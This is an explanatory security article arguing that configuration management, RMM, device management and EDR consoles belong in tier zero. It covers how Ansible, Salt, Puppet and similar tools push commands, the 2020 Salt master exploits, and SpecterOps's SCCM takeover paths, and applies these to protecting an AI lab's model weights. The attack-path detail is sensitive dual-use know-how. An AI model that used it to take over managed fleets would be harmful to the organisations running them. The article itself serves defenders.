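# Fleet management, configuration management and endpoint security consoles as tier-zero systems

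## What tier zero means and why management tools belong in it

Tier zero is the most protected class of an organisation's systems and accounts. An attacker who takes over one of them can control the organisation's most critical assets, directly or through other systems. Microsoft introduced the term for Windows networks, where it mainly meant the servers that hold everyone's accounts and the people who administer those servers. Security teams now apply it more widely, including to the central tools an organisation uses to manage its computers.

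An IT department with ten thousand machines cannot visit each one, so it uses tools that reach all of them from one place. Four kinds of tool matter here. Configuration management software, such as Ansible, Salt, Puppet or Chef, lets an engineer declare which packages, files and services a machine should have, then makes many hosts, mostly servers, match that declaration. A remote monitoring and management (RMM) platform lets IT staff watch, script and remotely control many computers. Managed service providers (MSPs), which run other organisations' IT, often handle all their customers through one such platform. Device management services, such as Microsoft Intune, or Jamf for Apple hardware, enrol and configure laptops and phones, and can erase them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on each host and lets an analyst cut the host off from the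 network or open a remote command line (a shell) on it.

All four have a management server, the central machine or hosted service that sends out instructions, and a console that administrators use to control it. Most also rely on an agent, a program on each host that carries out the instructions, usually with full privileges. Instructions take different routes in different tools, but in every family someone at the console can change what happens on the managed machines.

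### Microsoft's tier model

Active Directory is the directory of user, computer and group accounts on a Windows network and the permissions among them. Servers called domain controllers store the directory and check logins against it. A domain is one administrative unit of the network, and a forest is a group of domains that share a directory structure. Whoever controls a domain controller can act as any user in the domain.

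For a long time administrators had little advice on how to protect this beyond "least privilege". SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero — Part 1* (2023) puts the gap between the arrival of Active Directory and Microsoft's first concrete guidance on dividing up access at thirteen years. (SpecterOps is a security company that makes BloodHound, a program that maps the routes an attacker could take through a directory.)

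The guidance was a response to credential theft. When an administrator logs on to a computer, that computer holds credentials that prove the administrator's identity, such as login tickets, a hash of the password, or sometimes the password itself. An attacker who controls the computer can steal these credentials and reuse them elsewhere. So if a domain administrator logs on to a receptionist's infected laptop to fix the printer, the attacker may gain control of the whole network.

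Microsoft responded by sorting administrative accounts into three tiers. Tier 0 controls the organisation's identities, tier 1 its servers and applications, and tier 2 its workstations and devices. UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* still publishes these definitions, with the university's own additions. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* bars domain administrators from logging on to ordinary servers or workstations, and server administrators from logging on to workstations. This keeps powerful credentials off machines that attackers can easily reach, but it requires extra accounts. In *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin* (2017), Microsoft field engineer David Loder calculated that a person who administers all three tiers needs four accounts, including an everyday one for email.

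Microsoft's formal definition of tier 0 starts with direct control of enterprise identities and includes every account, group or other asset with "direct or indirect administrative control of the Active Directory forest, domains, or domain controllers", and everything inside them. Microsoft added that all tier 0 assets are equally sensitive because they all effectively control each other.

Loder applied the word "indirect" in that definition to the other services that run on domain controllers. The antivirus agent, the asset inventory agent, the configuration management agent and the agent that ships logs to the security team all run with full system privileges and are controlled from a console. Each of those platforms is therefore a tier 0 system, and the people who run it are tier 0 administrators, even if they haven't been told so. The same applies to the virtualisation platform if the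 domain controllers are virtual machines, and to the storage beneath it. Loder warned that some organisations that carry out this exercise will find that they have no tier 1 or tier 2.

The case for treating management tools as tier zero is therefore about as old as the tier model. Microsoft later listed the roles that need its highest level of security. That list, which SpecterOps reproduced, includes administrators of "any management or security tool with agents installed on those systems", meaning the systems that host the directory.

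### Clean sources and control paths

The tiers rest on a more general idea, the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* requires all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object they secure. A system's security dependencies are all the things its security relies on, including anything that controls it. If an antivirus console can send commands to a domain controller, both the console and the laptop used to operate it have to be at least as well defended as the domain controller. Microsoft allows one notable exception, for personal and partner devices that access ordinary business resources, but does not extend it to privileged work.

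Microsoft had written that whatever controls an object is a dependency of that object. The 2023 SpecterOps article argues that the converse is also true, so every dependency of an object has a kind of control over it, even if no permission records that control. A computer controls the user who is logged on to it because it holds that user's credentials, and hardware controls the operating system that runs on it. If a domain controller runs an EDR agent, everyone who can operate the EDR console controls the domain controller, since most such agents let analysts run commands on the host. SpecterOps says some of these agents would work well for an attacker as ready-made remote-control implants.

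"Control" here is deliberately broad and covers any relationship that can contribute to compromising an asset or affect whether it keeps working. Whether an asset keeps working matters for tools that can erase or isolate machines, since an attacker may only want to stop those machines. Because a relationship only has to contribute to a compromise, a password that is useless without a hardware key is still a dependency of the account and needs protection.

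Given this understanding of control, SpecterOps found Microsoft's definition unclear. The definition refers first to direct control and then to "direct or indirect" control without explaining either. It also refers to all the assets in the forest, which doesn't settle whether an account that controls every asset but one belongs in tier zero. SpecterOps proposed a shorter definition, in which tier zero consists of the assets that control enterprise identities and everything those assets depend on for their security.

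The two definitions differ in some cases, such as an identity management system that creates and deletes staff accounts but has no rights over the domain controllers. Loder was unsure whether such a system belonged in tier zero. By Microsoft's definition it ought to, but if attackers took it over, the directory itself would remain intact and the organisation could recover more easily. SpecterOps's definition includes it because it controls enterprise identities, and does not require every member of tier zero to control every other.

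The general rule behind all of this is that a system is as sensitive as the most sensitive thing it can control, directly or through a chain. It can be put a little more exactly. Let v(x) stand for the damage an attacker could do with system x alone. Draw an arrow from x to y whenever x can run code on y, log in to it or change its configuration. A control path is any chain of such arrows. The sensitivity of x is then

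s(x) = the largest v(y), taken over x itself and every y that some control path from x reaches.

If x and y each have a path to the other, they therefore have the same sensitivity, which is what Microsoft had in mind when it called all tier 0 assets equivalent. Where the arrows run only one way, as with the identity management system, the equivalence fails. A single new arrow can also raise the sensitivity of a whole branch of the network at once. For example, an antivirus console becomes tier zero when someone installs its agent on one domain controller, even if nobody changes the console itself.

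The rule measures how much is at stake in an attack, not how hard the attack would be. The formula counts every arrow in full, even those an attacker can use only if two or three other conditions are met. SpecterOps accepts this overcounting. For the folders that organise a directory, its *What is Tier Zero — Part 2* (2023) recommends treating any folder that contains a tier zero object as tier zero, even where control of the folder might give an attacker nothing, because wrongly leaving a folder out would be worse.

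### Identity systems first, then whatever can run code on them

Mapping every control relationship in a real organisation is a large job. Microsoft describes thousands of these relationships, which build on each other or loop back. SpecterOps therefore splits the work into two phases in the documentation for its commercial BloodHound product.

Phase one covers the identity systems that are tier zero almost everywhere. Besides the domain controllers and their administrators, which the product finds by itself, these include:

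- certificate authorities, which issue the digital certificates that computers and users can log in with;
- federation servers, which let people use one login across several organisations or services;
- the servers that synchronise Active Directory with Microsoft's cloud directory, Entra ID;
- vaults for administrators' passwords, such as CyberArk.

Phase two adds any system that can execute code on the phase one systems or has other privileged control over them. Most management tools are added in this phase.

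The standard example is Microsoft Configuration Manager, still widely known as SCCM, which installs software and runs scripts across a fleet of Windows machines. If it manages the domain controllers, an attacker who takes over the SCCM server can run code on them and from there control every account. Andy Robbins, a co-creator of BloodHound, uses the same example in *How to Define Tier-Zero Assets in Active Directory Security* (2023) and concludes that SCCM is then a tier zero system. He adds that this route demands more sophistication from the attacker than going for the identity systems directly. That is fair if the attacker must first break into the server, but much less true if they have stolen an administrator's login to the console, which is designed to send commands to machines.

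SpecterOps' *Misconfiguration Manager* (2024) points out that Configuration Manager has a setting that enrols domain controllers as clients. An organisation can leave it off, but that may not be enough to keep the tool from having control over them. When Configuration Manager sets up a new computer over the network, it uses a special account to join the machine to the domain, and that account becomes the owner of the machine's entry in the directory. If someone later promotes the machine to domain controller, the account still owns the entry, so a control path remains even if the tool no longer manages the machine. UT Austin avoids case-by-case judgement by naming the Configuration Manager (SCCM) server, the backup system and the remote desktop gateway in its tier 0, alongside the domain administrators.

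Classifying all these tools as tier zero is compatible with Loder's most insistent advice, which is to keep the tier small. The label protects nothing if it applies to everything, and Loder would rather see five tier 0 credentials than a hundred, since each one is another thing an attacker might already hold. But leaving a tool off the list does not make it less dangerous. The tier can be kept small by limiting what the tools can do, for example by taking a tool's agent off the domain controllers or removing rights its service account never needed.

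### The enterprise access model

Microsoft has since replaced the tiers. It now recommends the old model only for isolated Active Directory environments, and for everyone else offers the model in Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, which extends to cloud services, outside partners and access by programs. The tiers became planes and pathways:

| Old tier | Enterprise access model | What it covers |
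|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane | Identity systems and whatever else enforces access decisions |
| Tier 1 | Management plane | IT management functions that span the enterprise |
| Tier 1 | Data/workload plane | Applications and data, each with its own administrators |
| Tier 2 | User and application access | Staff, partners, customers and programs that use the systems |

By this table alone, a configuration management server or an RMM platform belongs in the management plane, one level below the control plane. But Microsoft also requires that nobody be able to control a higher plane from a lower one, and a management server with an agent on a domain controller breaks that rule. The organisation then has to either protect the server as part of the control plane or cut its connection to the domain controller.

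Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* places the business value in the data/workload plane and gives both planes above it inherent control over it. An attacker who wants the data can therefore reach it from the management plane without touching the directory. This route is plainer in the new model than in the tier model, which focused on domain controllers and made it easy to overlook.

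### Critical assets outside the directory

For an AI lab, the main attack route may be through the management plane. A lab's most valuable asset is often its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Weights are held in files on storage systems and in the memory of servers that need not belong to any Windows domain. Microsoft puts "models, and intellectual property" in the data/workload plane, together with data stores.

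Suppose a lab without Active Directory manages its staff's Mac laptops with Jamf, handles logins through the identity provider Okta, and configures its Linux servers with Ansible. If tier zero means control over forests, domains and domain controllers, this lab has no tier-zero systems. SpecterOps's definition would include Okta and its dependencies, but it could still miss the Ansible server if that server has no control over anyone's identity. Yet the Ansible server can run code on every weight host, meaning any machine that stores the weights or loads them in readable form.

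In *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft*, Justin Kohler (2026), SpecterOps's chief product officer, reports meeting organisations built roughly like this, which run on Okta and Jamf with neither Active Directory nor Entra ID. He also writes that the company's attack-simulation teams have used Jamf to take over an entire organisation without setting off any detections. At another client, any employee with an account provisioned through Okta could take over critical GitHub repositories, and with them powerful cloud roles that the client used to build and deploy its software. These are a vendor's anecdotes from a product announcement, with no clients named and no attack steps given, so they are weak evidence of how common such attack paths are. They do show that a path can run from a laptop management console or an ordinary staff account to the most valuable systems even when each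 administrator along the way has configured their own platform correctly.

SpecterOps (2026) argues in a datasheet that business-critical assets outside the traditional tier-zero boundary, such as a hospital's health records or a technology company's code repository, deserve as much scrutiny as those inside it. Its customers can now draw a protected zone around any asset they choose, and SpecterOps names endpoint management platforms among the candidates. The community projects in SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Library* include one that maps permissions in the servers that run Ansible jobs, one for Jamf, and a proof of concept that traces paths from software development platforms into the cloud services where companies train and host machine learning models.

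Extending the definition to weights only requires giving the weight hosts their own high v, alongside the identity systems, and following the arrows backwards from both. The identity systems stay in tier zero because whoever controls them can log in as a researcher with access to the weights. The configuration server also belongs there in its own right. By Loder's test of recoverability, theft of the weights is worse than compromise of the identity management system, because an organisation can rebuild a directory and reset every password in it but cannot take back a copy of the weights.

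## How one instruction reaches every host

An engineer might use a fleet management tool to install jq, a small program for reading structured text, on 1,000 machines. That change is harmless, but anyone else who gains access to the tool can use it to install harmful software. What they would have to steal to gain that access depends on how the tool delivers its instructions.

### Ansible logs in to each host

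Ansible needs no agent and reaches hosts over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a Linux machine remotely. The engineer writes a playbook, a text file that names a group of hosts and the state they should be in, and runs it from a machine called the control node. Ansible then looks up the group in its inventory, logs in to each host, copies over a small program called a module, runs it and deletes it, according to *How Ansible works* by Red Hat, which develops Ansible. Modules make only the changes needed, so a host that already has jq stays as it was.

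With the free version of Ansible, anyone who can log in to the control node and use its credentials can run a playbook. Red Hat also sells a platform whose web console, automation controller, lets administrators decide who may run which jobs.

A host managed by Ansible uses an SSH key to verify where an instruction came from. Red Hat's *Improve the security of nodes managed by Ansible Automation Platform* recommends creating one service account for Ansible on every host and letting it log in only with a key. The host stores the public half of the key and accepts a login from anyone who has the private half. It doesn't check whether anyone approved the playbook behind the login. The account can run any command as root, the Linux user with full privileges, without a password, because future jobs may need any command. Red Hat also recommends that hosts accept this account only from the controller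 and the machines that run jobs for it, so a thief who copies the key to another computer can't use it from there.

Unless someone sets up logging, the only output is what appears on the engineer's screen. The Ansible documentation describes three places to save it: a file on the control node, the system log of each managed host, or the platform's database. Hosts usually record the SSH login, but that entry shows little of what the module did.

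### Salt broadcasts to connected agents

In Salt's usual mode the connection runs the other way, from an agent on each host, called a minion, to the management server, called the master. According to Salt Project's *Understanding SaltStack*, the minion keeps a connection open to port 4505 on the master to listen for commands, and uses port 4506 to fetch files and return results. When the engineer orders the installation, the master sends the command down all the open connections at once. The message is usually under a kilobyte, according to Salt Project's *Salt Topology*, and one master can manage thousands of hosts.

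Before sending a command, the master checks whether the user may run it on the target hosts. The rules for this can be narrow, as in an example from Salt Project's *Access Control System* that lets one user run only a few functions on the web servers, while another can run everything. By default, Salt does not enforce these rules on people who run it through sudo, the Linux command for acting as another user, but Salt Project's *Configuring the Salt Master* lists a setting that does. Users limited to seemingly harmless functions may also still have broad power. For example, permission to install any package from any source is close to permission to run any command, because packages contain installation scripts that run as root. Red Hat's *Security best practices* similarly says that any command permitted through sudo amounts to full root access if it can open a shell or change system files.

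Minions recognise the master by its keys. On its first start, a minion looks for a machine named "salt" on the network and sends it a public key. Once an administrator accepts that key, the master returns its own public key and a shared encryption key for jobs. The master replaces the shared key every 24 hours by default, and also when it restarts or an administrator deletes a minion. O'Reilly's *Introduction*, a chapter from a book on Salt, points out that an attacker on one minion can watch commands going out to the others, because all minions have the shared key. This access alone does not let the attacker send commands, because the minion doesn't have the master's private key.

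In this exchange, an administrator approves each minion, but by default a new minion accepts as its master whichever machine answers to the right name. Salt Project's *Multi-Master-PKI Tutorial With Failover* describes how to fix this by putting a verification key on the minion in advance so that it can check the master's signature.

Minions run as root by default because most of their work needs it. Since version 3006, the Linux packages have run the master under an unprivileged account instead of root. That protects the master's own machine somewhat, but Salt Project's *Customizing the Salt Master or Minion user* warns that such a master can still push arbitrary configurations to minions running as root.

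Each minion returns its result to the master, which deletes job records after 24 hours by default. Salt Project's *Storing Job Results in an External System* explains how to send copies to an outside database, either from the master or directly from the minions. An organisation that discovers a break-in after a weekend will need those copies to see jobs the master has already deleted.

### Puppet and Chef agents collect their configuration

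With Puppet, the engineer adds jq to the configuration code on the server and doesn't have to send a command to the hosts. Every 30 minutes by default, the agent on each host sends the server facts about the machine. The server combines these with the code to compile a catalog, a list of everything that should be true of that host, and the agent applies it as root. If the check-ins are spread evenly, about 33 of the 1,000 hosts get jq each minute. Chef works much the same way, except that its agent downloads the code and compiles it on the host.

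Instructions can therefore come only from people who can edit the code or decide which hosts receive which parts of it. A Puppet agent checks that the server's certificate comes from the organisation's own Puppet certificate authority, then applies whatever catalog the server sends. Chef agents also rely on the server's certificate. The agents keep local logs and can report each run's outcome to the server.

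Changes made through the server persist because each agent pulls its configuration again at every run. If someone removes jq from a host, the agent reinstalls it at the next run. It would do the same with an attacker's program, so cleaning the hosts has no lasting effect until the code on the server is fixed.

### RMM and device management agents check in

An RMM technician picks a package or script and a group of machines in a web console, then presses a button. Many RMM agents keep a connection open, so the job can start within seconds. Device management is often slower. Laptops under Intune check in roughly every eight hours, though the service can prompt them to check in sooner. Macs under Jamf check in every 15 minutes by default.

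Any console account with the right to deploy software can issue the instruction. So can any program with an API token, a string of characters that lets software use the console without a person logging in. Some people with neither can still influence a deployment. For example, Intune assigns software to groups in Entra ID, so someone who can add machines to a group can extend an existing assignment to them.

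Enrolment sets which server a machine trusts. The machine's agent then accepts instructions over its authenticated connection to that server and can install software as root, or as SYSTEM on Windows. The console shows whether each installation worked and normally keeps an audit log of who ordered it, while the agent keeps a log on the machine. If an MSP or the vendor runs the server, it also holds the central record.

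### EDR consoles open a session on a host

Analysts mainly use the remote shell in an EDR console to investigate one machine at a time. CrowdStrike calls this feature Real Time Response and Microsoft calls it live response. It would be an unusual way to install jq on 1,000 hosts, but a program could do it. CrowdStrike's API, for example, can open sessions on many hosts as a batch.

Vendors usually require a separate permission to open such sessions, beyond the one for reading alerts, and often another to run scripts rather than just basic commands. The agent accepts a session because the request comes through its authenticated connection to the vendor's service, and it runs the commands with root or SYSTEM privileges. The console records the session, but an attacker who misuses the console controls the tool that defenders would rely on to notice the misuse.

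### Keys, databases and backups

In all five designs, the host can check where an instruction came from but not whether the organisation wanted it sent. Anything that can put an instruction into the trusted channel therefore has the same power as the console.

The Salt master uses a "root key" to recognise commands from its root user. F-Secure's *SaltStack authorization bypass*, the advisory on the flaws attackers exploited in 2020, says that someone who obtains this key can run administrative commands on the master remotely. The master's private key is harder to misuse, since the thief must also get minions to connect to an impostor master. In recent versions, a cluster of masters uses a shared secret to admit new members, and in one configuration a new master receives the accepted minion keys and configuration files from an existing one. Salt also issues login tokens that last 12 hours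 by default, each with the rights of the user who requested it.

Automation controller keeps its SSH keys and cloud passwords encrypted in a database. According to Red Hat's *Understand how Ansible Automation Platform manages secrets*, it derives each encryption key from a secret in a file called SECRET_KEY, the name of the database field and the number of the record. Someone with the database already has the last two, so they need only the file to decrypt every credential stored there. The file is unencrypted because the service has to read it at startup. Red Hat's *Recommended security practices for access controls* warns that anyone with root access to the controller may be able to decrypt the credentials.

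A backup that contains both the database and the file is as sensitive as the live server, and many more people may be able to read it. Replacing SECRET_KEY after a leak doesn't protect existing backups. Red Hat's *Understand secret handling* notes that the replacement tool saves a copy of the old key on the server, and an old database backup will still open with that key. If the SSH keys in the backup still work on the hosts, the organisation has to replace those too.

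The controller also lets people use a credential without seeing it, so when someone leaves, nobody has to change the keys they used. But a person who can run any playbook with a credential can do everything the credential allows, so hiding it mainly limits theft.

Attackers can also gain control through plug-ins. Ansible can load plug-ins that change how it connects to hosts, where it gets its inventory and how it logs. Salt's master loads custom modules from directories on its disk, so anyone who can write to those directories may be able to take control of the master. If Ansible builds its inventory from labels in a cloud account, anyone who can edit the labels can also change which machines a job reaches.

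The instruction contains only the package name, "jq". Each host downloads the package from a repository and runs its installation scripts as root. Linux distributions sign their packages, so an attacker who takes over a download server still can't push a malicious package to hosts that check the signatures. If hosts install from an in-house repository without checking signatures, the repository's maintainers effectively have root on all of them.

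### When merge rights make someone an administrator

Most teams keep their playbooks or Salt configurations in a Git repository. An engineer proposes a change on a branch, and someone with merge rights adds it to the main branch. Red Hat recommends mandatory code review for these changes. The review matters because Ansible treats the playbook, inventory and credentials it is given as "the source of truth", and any outside check on them has to happen before the job starts.

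Red Hat's *Configure playbooks to use source control management (SCM) systems* describes an option that fetches the latest files from source control whenever a job launches. If a nightly job installs updates on all 1,000 hosts in a fleet with this option on, someone who merges a new line into the playbook has it running as root on every host by morning, without needing an SSH key or an account on the controller. Red Hat also suggests letting a Git event trigger a job directly. This removes the need for a separate build system, which leaves attackers fewer things to target, but it can also remove the last human step between a merge and its execution.

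Playbooks often use roles, which are reusable bundles of tasks that can live outside the main repository. By default, the controller downloads the listed roles automatically. In Red Hat's example, a new commit to a role's repository takes effect without any change to the playbook repository. The role's maintainers, who may be in another team or outside the organisation, then have the same power as the playbook's maintainers.

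Some settings bypass review of the main branch. One in Automation controller lets a job run from a branch other than its usual one. According to the Ansible documentation for AWX, the open-source project behind the controller, such a job fetches the branch's newest version just before it starts. Anyone who can launch the job with that setting and push to an unprotected branch can run unreviewed code.

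Salt can do something similar with no unusual setting beyond the use of Git. Salt Project's *Git Fileserver Backend Walkthrough* explains that every branch becomes an environment from which hosts can take configuration. A host with no fixed environment reads the assignments in all branches when it applies its full configuration. So someone who can push a new branch may be able to get code onto hosts without merging anything. Administrators can prevent this by exposing only approved branches and giving each host a fixed environment.

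A build runner, a machine that automatically tests or deploys code when it changes, often has its own SSH key or API token for starting deployments. Someone who can edit its instructions may be able to use that credential for something else. The danger is greater if the runner also tests code from unreviewed branches, because that code can then run on the machine that has the credential.

Merge rights over a playbook give a developer control only of the machines it runs on, which may be just test machines. If the repository enforces a second person's approval, one stolen account is not enough to merge a change. But anyone who can turn that requirement off can merge a change alone, so the repository's administrators belong in tier zero if its contents run on tier-zero hosts.

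Salt Project's *Hardening Salt* recommends running particularly sensitive minions without a master. Such a minion can still be set to fetch its configuration from Git, in which case the control path starts at the repository.

### Why firewalls don't separate hosts that share a server

Organisations put firewalls between parts of a network to stop a break-in from spreading. Suppose an AI lab blocks all traffic between its office laptops and its weight hosts, but runs Salt minions on both that connect to the same master. The firewall has to let both groups reach the master. Each minion opens an outbound connection, and the master sends commands back over it, so the firewall lets them through.

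Salt minions need no open incoming ports, which Salt Project rightly counts as an advantage because strangers can't connect to them. But this doesn't protect the minions from the master. The firewall blocks the direct path from a laptop to a weight host, but the master still controls both.

Controlling a laptop that is one of the master's clients doesn't give an attacker control of the master. But the master has to accept connections from the office network, so any infected laptop may be able to exploit a flaw in its software. Ansible's control node is less exposed. It has to connect to hosts in every part of the network, but they don't need to connect to it, so a firewall can block connections from them. It needs that protection because it holds the keys to all of them.

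SpecterOps describes the same problem in Configuration Manager. An attacker with administrator access to it can run scripts on machines the attacker can't reach directly, including those in a separate network or Active Directory forest. If its database stores credentials for accounts in several forests, its administrators can decrypt them and use them to cross from one forest to another. If it has "network access accounts" in two forests, control of any single client can be enough to cross between them, without administrator access. SpecterOps advises managing the most sensitive systems from a separate installation that is protected as strongly as they are, or not managing them with Configuration Manager.

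Cloud-hosted RMM, device management and EDR services are even harder to contain with internal firewalls, because their agents connect to a server on the internet over ordinary encrypted web traffic, which most networks allow out. The same web console may therefore control two machines that can't send each other any traffic.

### What an attacker needs in order to command every host

The table assumes a typical installation in which one server manages all 1,000 machines. Any one item in the second or third column is enough unless the entry says otherwise.

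| Design | Access through the normal interface | Other access with the same effect | How soon hosts act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible over SSH | Use of the control node and its credentials, or a controller account that can run chosen code on all hosts | SSH private keys plus a network location the hosts accept; the controller's database plus SECRET_KEY; unreviewed write access to code that a fleet-wide job runs | As the control node works through the list |
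| Salt | An account with unrestricted commands on all minions | The root key plus network access to the master; control of the master process; write access to configuration that all minions apply | Seconds for a direct command; the next run for a configuration change |
| Puppet or Chef | Permission to change the code or assignments for all hosts | Write access to the repository the server deploys from; control of the build runner that deploys it; root on the server | Within about 30 minutes by default |
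| RMM or device management | A console account that can deploy software or scripts to all machines | An API token with the same rights; control of the server if the organisation hosts it | Seconds to hours, depending on the product |
| EDR response | A console account that can run scripts in response sessions, used on each host in turn | An API token with response rights | Seconds per host, if the host is online |

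## Configuration servers taken over through flaws and unsafe defaults

Some flaws in a management server let an attacker command its hosts without stolen keys or a console account. In spring 2020, attackers used two such flaws against Salt masters across the internet.

### The Salt flaws of 2020

A Salt master has to answer some requests without authentication, because a new minion has no accepted key when it first makes contact. Consultants at the security company F-Secure found that the code handling these requests also let unauthenticated clients call two internal functions (CVE-2020-11651). One function queued a message for the master to broadcast to its minions, which would run any command in the message as root. The other returned the root key, which gives administrative control of the master.

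The second flaw, CVE-2020-11652, was in commands that read and write files on the master. Each command was supposed to stay inside one directory, but Salt added the caller's file name to the directory's path without checking whether the result was still inside that directory. These commands normally required a login, so the flaw on its own mostly helped people who already had access. An attacker who had obtained the root key could use the flaw to read or overwrite any file on the master. A related function that looks up login tokens required no login but could read only files in a format that Salt could parse.

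Masters normally ran as root at the time, so the two flaws together gave an attacker root on the master and on every connected host. The minions were working as intended, since the commands came from their real master.

SaltStack released fixed versions of its software on 29 April 2020, and F-Secure published its advisory the next day. F-Secure withheld its exploit code but expected any competent attacker to write a reliable exploit within 24 hours. F-Secure had found more than 6,000 masters reachable from the public internet in a scan and doubted that all of them would update automatically. SaltStack had warned users not to expose masters to the internet, according to iTnews' *Hackers hit remotely rootable SaltStack systems*.

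The first publicly known break-ins happened on the evening of Saturday 2 May, US time. Ghost, a blogging platform, said it was breached at about 1:30 am UTC on 3 May, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2020). The certificate company DigiCert reported a break-in at 7 pm Mountain time, and LineageOS, a free operating system based on Android, reported one at about 8 pm Pacific time. All three happened within roughly three hours of each other.

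That timing fits an automated attack, and decoy masters provided more direct evidence of one. Tenable's *CVE-2020-11651, CVE-2020-11652* (2020) reports that Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs was running three decoys in different parts of the world and that attackers hit all three. Breen concluded that someone was scanning the whole internet and exploiting any masters they found. The attackers ran their program on the connected minions, not on the master.

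LineageOS took its services offline and rebuilt the affected servers. Its most valuable asset was probably the keys that sign its releases, since a thief could use them to make a malicious version look genuine. LineageOS kept those keys entirely separate from its main infrastructure, according to Dark Reading's *Attackers Exploit SaltStack Flaws to Compromise Open Source OS & Blogging Platform* (2020). It had also stopped building new releases on 30 April for an unrelated reason, so the attackers had no build in progress to tamper with.

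The attackers installed a cryptocurrency miner on Ghost's servers. Ghost discovered the break-in because the miner overloaded them. Ghost found no evidence that anyone had taken customer data, but it still changed every password and key and rebuilt all its servers. The firewalls it added in a hurry then caused connection problems for some customers' sites.

A post on Norton's user forum, *Cisco SaltStack Master Severs hacked, DigiCert also compromised*, repeats press reports of intrusions at Cisco and at Vates, which makes software for managing virtual machines.

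### DigiCert's transparency log

DigiCert is a certificate authority, a company that issues the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. An authority can issue a false certificate by mistake or because of an attack, so the industry keeps public logs where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. This system is called certificate transparency. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate. Chrome requires these timestamps before it will trust a certificate.

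The attackers took over the Salt master for CT2, one of DigiCert's logs. The servers it managed held the key that signs CT2's timestamps. Someone with the key could sign a timestamp for a false certificate without publishing the certificate in the log, so the website's real owner would not find it there. They would still have to obtain the false certificate, and DigiCert issued its certificates on separate systems.

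Rowley (2020) announced the break-in on DigiCert's behalf in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. Rowley doubted that the attackers had noticed the key, because they were running other software on the servers, made no effort to hide, and would have needed to know the system's layout to fetch it. But DigiCert could not prove that nobody had taken the key, so Rowley recommended treating it as stolen. DigiCert said only that the key "may have been exposed" in its public statement, *Moving forward* (2020).

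Other participants in the discussion asked why strangers could connect to the master. Rowley replied that DigiCert's hosting provider had no private networking when the log was set up, and that Salt then required a master with a public address. One participant, Matt Palmer, asked whether the address had to be open to the entire internet or whether a firewall could have admitted only known machines. Rowley repeated that the master had to be public-facing. Palmer's question was reasonable, since F-Secure was recommending that restriction to everyone who ran a master. DigiCert had planned to stop the log from signing on 1 May, the day before the attack, but postponed this after feedback from the industry.

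Chrome retired the log as of 19 May. The Chrome team explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) that it can't tell a log operator's accidents from deliberate misconduct, so it treats almost every incident as deliberate. It could be this strict because it required timestamps from more than one log. Böck pointed out in a security newsletter that a certificate with a suspect timestamp from CT2 therefore always had another from an unaffected log.

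Removing CT2 from Chrome altogether would have caused millions of valid certificates to fail. Chrome instead kept counting old CT2 timestamps towards the required number, provided that the certificate also had one from a log still in good standing. The cut-off for old timestamps was the moment CT2 stopped accepting new entries, about a day after the break-in. When another participant asked about that gap, O'Brien answered that an earlier cut-off would not have protected users any better, because the timestamp from the other log already protected them.

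### Why the intruders mined cryptocurrency

The attackers could have stolen keys or deployed ransomware, but iTnews reported that they appeared only to have installed mining software. The most likely explanation is that mining is easier to automate. A mining program earns money on any computer, so an attacker can use one script on thousands of masters without knowing whose they are. Stealing something valuable takes longer because the attacker has to search each network for it, and the number of vulnerable masters was falling as owners installed the fix.

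The known cases are also biased toward mining, which is easy to notice because it overloads processors. A spy could have used the same flaw to copy one file from each host without that effect. F-Secure found no reliable trace of the attack in Salt's logs and warned that a master's saved jobs might look normal afterward. By default, the master deletes those job records after a day. Thousands of masters were exposed, but only a handful of victims are publicly known, and nobody knows how many quieter intrusions there were.

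Such an intruder could have had every minion return its private keys and passwords through the master's normal channel for results. They could also have created a hidden account on each host that would have kept working after the owner updated Salt. If some minions had been weight hosts, root access would have been enough to read the weights, although moving such large files out of the network takes longer than stealing a key. Extortionists could have encrypted every host at once, as others did in 2021 through Kaseya's RMM platform.

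### Control paths with no flaw to patch

SaltStack could fix its two flaws with an update because its developers had never intended the behavior. Attackers can gain the same kind of control through Microsoft Configuration Manager (SCCM) when it is working as designed. SpecterOps catalogued 22 techniques for attacking SCCM or misusing it after a break-in, many of which SpecterOps staff had used in clients' networks.

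The most common problem SpecterOps finds is a network access account with too many privileges. SCCM clients use this shared account to download files when they can't log in as themselves, for example before a new computer has joined the domain. The account only needs permission to read those files, but SpecterOps very often finds that it has administrator rights over every client, SCCM itself or the whole domain. This can happen because SCCM uses many accounts for different jobs, and an administrator who finds this confusing may use one powerful account for all of them. Since clients hold the account's credentials, an attacker who controls one client may be able to recover them.

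In one case, SpecterOps's testers began with an ordinary employee's access to SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. There they found the files SCCM uses to start up new computers, which had no password. A certificate in those files let them request the credentials of the network access account, which had administrator rights on every machine that SCCM managed.

The account that joins new computers to the domain is also exposed. According to SpecterOps, any computer that boots over the network from SCCM can obtain the account's credentials. The account still owns the computers it joined that later become domain controllers, so an attacker could use an ordinary office computer to gain control of a domain controller.

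In another test, the tester found a database password in a script in a shared folder. They used it to log in to one database, then followed links through two more to SCCM's central database. After cracking an administrator's password there, they made themselves a full SCCM administrator. The domain controllers were enrolled as SCCM clients, so the tester could use SCCM's deployment feature to run a program on one.

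Administrators could have prevented most of this by choosing accounts and passwords more carefully, but not the attack described in SpecterOps' *SCCM Hierarchy Takeover with High Availability* (2024). An organisation can set up a standby SCCM server to take over if the main one fails, and Microsoft requires the standby server's account to be an administrator on the main server. An attacker with any ordinary domain account can prompt the standby server to log in to a machine the attacker controls, then relay that login to the main server. By default, the main server does not require the digital signatures that would expose the relay, so it accepts the attacker as the standby server. In a laboratory, SpecterOps used this attack to make an ordinary user a full SCCM administrator.

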